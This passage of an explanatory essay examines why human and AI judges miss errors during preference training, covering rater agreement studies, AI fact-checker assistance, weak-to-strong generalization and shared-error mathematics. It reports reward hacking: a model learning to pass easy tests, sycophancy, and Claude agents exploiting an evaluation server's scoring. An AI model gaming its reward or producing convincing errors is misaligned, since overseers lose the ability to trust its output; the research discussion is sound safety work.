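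Calibration cannot correct an error that voters miss, because AutoEval is calibrated against their votes. If voters ignore wrong dates, an AutoEval that predicted their votes perfectly would also ignore wrong dates, and its validation results would be excellent. AutoEval's own mistakes may not average out either, even over thousands of votes, because the votes all come from one judge.

The limitation matters more when a developer trains on the same preferences. Arena trained image generators on 5 million votes combined with explicit criteria, and one of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live ranking. The rise is good evidence that people liked the new images. For text, a similar rise could come from better answers or from errors that readers find convincing. Voters could not tell which, and a reward model trained on their votes would not separate the two either. A separate check,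 like Arena's factuality ranking, would help where the answers contain claims that someone can look up.

### Making judges more sensitive

There is little direct evidence that giving judges more time would help. Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits. Their programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, 558 seconds compared with 540, and made more mistakes. But the answer key for the reading questions came from people without a time limit, so readers with enough time can evidently work out the answers.

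Adding judges helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1 percent of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6 percent of the time. If five raters were each right 75.1 percent of the time and erred independently on equally hard sentences, their majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. The shortfall suggests that the raters tended to miss the same errors. Pooling ratings removes mistakes that only a few raters make, but training can still exploit the ones that most raters share.

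Practice raised individual accuracy to 82.7 percent in a later round. Experts start out even more accurate, and earlier comparisons found that they catch factual errors that crowd workers miss. But experienced judges can still miss errors, as the programmers in the 2024 experiment did even though they knew Python and could run the code.

Developers can also give judges a critique written by a model. According to a summary by Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides, has helped only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation can lead raters to defer to the assistant every time.

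Jain and colleagues measured that risk with an AI fact-checker that searches the web. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the majority vote of unaided raters. The researchers gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these 280 sentences.

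Seeing the automated fact-checker's reasoning and verdict mainly pushed raters towards agreeing with it. They did better on the sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had judged wrongly, with no significant overall gain. Seeing only the search results and selected quotations made raters better at telling true from false. Their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the fact-checker was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

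The best system was right 91.3 percent of the time. It accepted the fact-checker's confident verdicts and settled the other sentences by a majority vote of people who could see the evidence. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. An assistant that helps novices may therefore make experienced raters less accurate, so developers have to keep testing it.

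All these figures are for judges rating ordinary model answers. Nobody in the experiment trained a model on the improved ratings. A system that misjudges 9 percent of sentences fails to penalize some errors, and a model trained on its judgments might learn to make more of them.

The strongest remedy is to compute the reward from an outcome, such as a correct final number or a program that passes thorough tests. The reward then doesn't depend on what a judge notices, although the tests still have to cover what matters. In the programming experiment, two easy tests served as a rough outcome measure, and the model learned to pass easy tests. Developers who have identified a particular bias can also subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty that stops sycophancy from rising, but it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they have not yet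 tested the full method in training.

None of these remedies solves the problem for questions whose answers nobody can check yet, such as what will happen in ten years or whether a new research idea will work out. More time and better critics may expose weak reasoning, but no expert knows the right answer and no test can determine the reward. A developer can reward the quality of the argument instead, but may then get better arguments for wrong conclusions.

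### Learning more than the judges know

A capable base model could plausibly overcome its judges' limits, because it has already read about most subjects and may know more than the people grading it. If their grades generally favour correct answers, the model may learn to answer correctly and ignore the scattered mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and outperforms it.

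The best evidence for relying on the base model comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which used no human labels. Its method searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that satisfy simple rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. It then trains the model on those labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | The model's own labels |
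|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | not reported | 90.9% |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | not reported | 77.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | not reported | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The third result is weaker evidence on this question than it appears, because its test measured agreement with a majority of four people. The method may have removed individual noise while keeping any mistake the majority shared. The first result is more relevant because it concerns false beliefs that many people hold, although the researchers couldn't rule out that the base model had seen the test during its training.

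Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model built from the model's own labels and the other with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The assistants scored about the same on average. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code. Another reward model scored the assistants, so this is good evidence that the method can replace ordinary labelling, but weaker evidence that it avoids errors reward models miss.

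In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in weak-to-strong training, in which a small Qwen model supervised a larger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability the training recovered. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in seven days. A team of Claude agents, after five more days, recovered 97 percent. But the agents could score their attempts on an evaluation server, which a developer would not have for questions nobody can grade. Anthropic says the agents also exploited the scoring in unexpected ways, and The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared in production.

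Whether a model learns the truth from imperfect labels depends on what else could explain those labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. On political statements, most methods sorted claims by political leaning even when prompted to judge whether they were true. The experiments used Llama models and did not include weak-to-strong training, so newer systems may do better. Worryingly, a developer without correct labels would not have seen the failure.

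Pooling many weak judges does not solve this problem if they share an error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account, and a simple case shows the main point. Let $f$ be the truth, $c$ an error that all judges share and $\varepsilon_j$ the remaining error of judge $j$. If the developer averages the labels with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, the result is

$$\sum_j w_j\,(f + c + \varepsilon_j) = f + c + \sum_j w_j \varepsilon_j.$$

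Good weights can shrink the last term, but every choice of weights leaves $c$ unchanged. Disagreement between the judges can't reveal $c$ either, because the labels would be the same if the truth were $f + c$ and the judges shared no error.

The trained model may still avoid the supervisors' shared error if it cannot represent that error. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the model trained on one group ends up with an error of 3 and the model trained on the other with an error of 6. This probably helps large language models little, because they can represent nearly any pattern in people's preferences, including a liking for confident mistakes. The theory covers only linear learners, so it applies to language models by analogy.

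Li and Cai show that a developer can use a limited number of correct labels to determine how to weight the supervisors. The number needed depends on the accuracy required and the number of supervisors, and does not grow with the size of the model's representation. For chatbots, those labels could come from experts who check a random sample of answers, including answers the model wrote after training, when its errors may have become more convincing.
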